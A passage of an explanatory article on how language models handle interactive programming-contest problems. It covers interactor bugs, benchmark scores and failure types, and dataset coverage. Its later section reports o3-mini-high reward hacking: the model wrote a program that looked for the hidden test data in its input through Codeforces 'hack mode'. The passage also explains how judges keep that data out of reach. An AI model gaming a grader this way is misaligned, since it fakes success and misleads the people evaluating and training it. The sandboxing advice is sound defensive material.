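Fifteen accepted programs are much better than one because they may use different strategies. But even if they were a random sample that the models had not already used for repairs, finding no false rejections among them would rule out only false-rejection rates above 18%, with 95% confidence. Li and colleagues also submitted up to five model-written solutions per problem to the official judges, where the rules allowed it, but do not report an agreement rate.

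In one problem that needed experts, Codeforces 1847E, the hidden data is a list of whole numbers from 1 to 4. The program picks three positions, and the reply is the area of the triangle whose side lengths are the numbers at those positions, or 0 if they form no triangle. If the replies cannot determine the list, the program must print −1.

The models' interactor treated a list of four or more numbers as determined by the replies whenever three of them formed a triangle. But the lists 1, 1, 1, 2 and 1, 1, 1, 4 give identical replies to every query. The three 1s form a triangle in both lists, and any query that includes the last number returns 0. The correct answer for both is therefore −1, which the interactor rejected.

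The experts replaced the assumption with a direct test. The new interactor looks for a different list that would give the same replies by changing one number or swapping two. Li and colleagues compared this test with a search of every list of three to nine numbers, almost 350,000 in all, and the test missed no ambiguous list. This is strong evidence that the test always works, but not proof, because the problem allows up to 5,000 numbers.

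### How models scored

Li and colleagues tested 16 model configurations, with ten attempts at each problem. The strongest models in the study came out in late 2025, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. The table shows five of them. The first column of figures is the share of attempts that passed, and the others divide up the failures:

| Model | Passed | Wrong answer | Protocol violation | Budget overrun | Deadlock | Other |
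|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 55.4% | 62.4% | 12.0% | 11.9% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.2% | 61.2% | 15.8% | 10.1% | 1.9% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 33.2% | 64.7% | 13.2% | 7.4% | 2.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4% | 42.4% | 10.5% | 3.1% | 40.1% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 50.5% | 12.4% | 8.2% | 1.2% | 27.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed 80% of its attempts at easy problems and 37% at hard ones. With five attempts per problem, it solved 96% of the easy problems and 60% of the hard ones.

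Most failures were wrong answers from programs that had followed the rules. For GPT-5.2, deadlocks, protocol violations and budget overruns made up 28% of failures. If all of those programs had passed, its score would have risen from 54% to 67%. Fixing only these errors would have raised it less, because some of the programs would then have given wrong answers.

A program that exceeds its query budget may lack an efficient method. Deadlocks more often come from mistakes in reading input or writing output. GPT-OSS-120B's high deadlock rate came partly from programs that never sent a query and instead waited indefinitely to read the hidden data as ordinary input.

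In a separate comparison on 150 problems, Li and colleagues gave programs the hidden data at the start. GPT-5.2's score rose from 51% to 77%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's from 31% to 56%. Finding the hidden data was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but many programs failed even when they had it.

Showing models a template for reading, writing and flushing raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score in Python from 6.0% to 13.1%, but GPT-5.2's score fell from 55.0% to 54.4%. When GPT-5.2 received feedback after failed attempts, the share of problems it solved rose from 53% to 68% over five rounds, and protocol violations fell from 14% to 4% of the remaining failures. With five independent attempts instead, it solved 71%.

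### Few datasets include them

Most datasets, including CodeContests+, avoid interactive problems because each problem needs its own interactor. Li and colleagues count 17 interactive problems in CodeElo, 21 in LiveCodeBench Pro and 23 in LiveOIBench, a benchmark of olympiad problems. They find none in CodeContests, LiveCodeBench or the older benchmark APPS.

With 21 problems, each one changes a model's score by almost five percentage points, so these benchmarks measure interactive ability only roughly. Reinforcement learning on contest datasets without interactive problems doesn't reward a model for choosing good queries or flushing its output, though the model may learn these skills from other text.

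### Programs that look for the hidden data

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng et al., 2025) found that OpenAI's models did poorly on interactive problems. The rating of o4-mini-high was 2,116 overall but only about 1,500 on these problems, and most of o3-mini's interactive submissions ended in deadlock.

They also noticed that o3-mini-high sometimes tried to exploit "hack mode". On Codeforces, contestants can "hack" each other's programs by submitting tests that make them fail. For an interactive problem, such a test must include the hidden data. In the published example, the model wrote a program that looked for this data in its own input and would have printed it as the answer. In another attempt at that problem, the model gave little more than a fixed guess after less than a minute of reasoning.

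Zheng and colleagues call o3-mini-high's attempt reward hacking. They suggest that the model's training had not emphasised interactive problems and that it tried a shortcut when it could not find a real solution. GPT-OSS-120B's programs also tried to read hidden data, but Li and colleagues attribute this to a misunderstanding of the task. The evidence of an exploit is stronger for o3-mini-high, because it described the plan openly in its response and acknowledged that a real solution would have to make queries. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and it can't be estimated from their examples, which come from a single problem.

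The attempt should fail on a sound judge, because the submission never receives the hidden data. The system that gives rewards should therefore not accept any format that includes this data, whether the format is meant for hacks or for local testing. As with checkers, the judge should be separate from the submission, and the test file must be outside the submission's sandbox. Some olympiad problems replace printed queries with function calls and combine the submission with a small judge program. If both run in one process, the submission may be able to read the hidden data from memory, so that data should stay in a separate process.

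The interactor can also leak the hidden data by mistake. An author who means to print the range of possible numbers might print the hidden number instead, and every correct solution could still pass. A developer can check for such leaks with a program that makes no queries and prints whatever it reads as its answer. If this program passes a test that should require queries, the hidden data has probably leaked.
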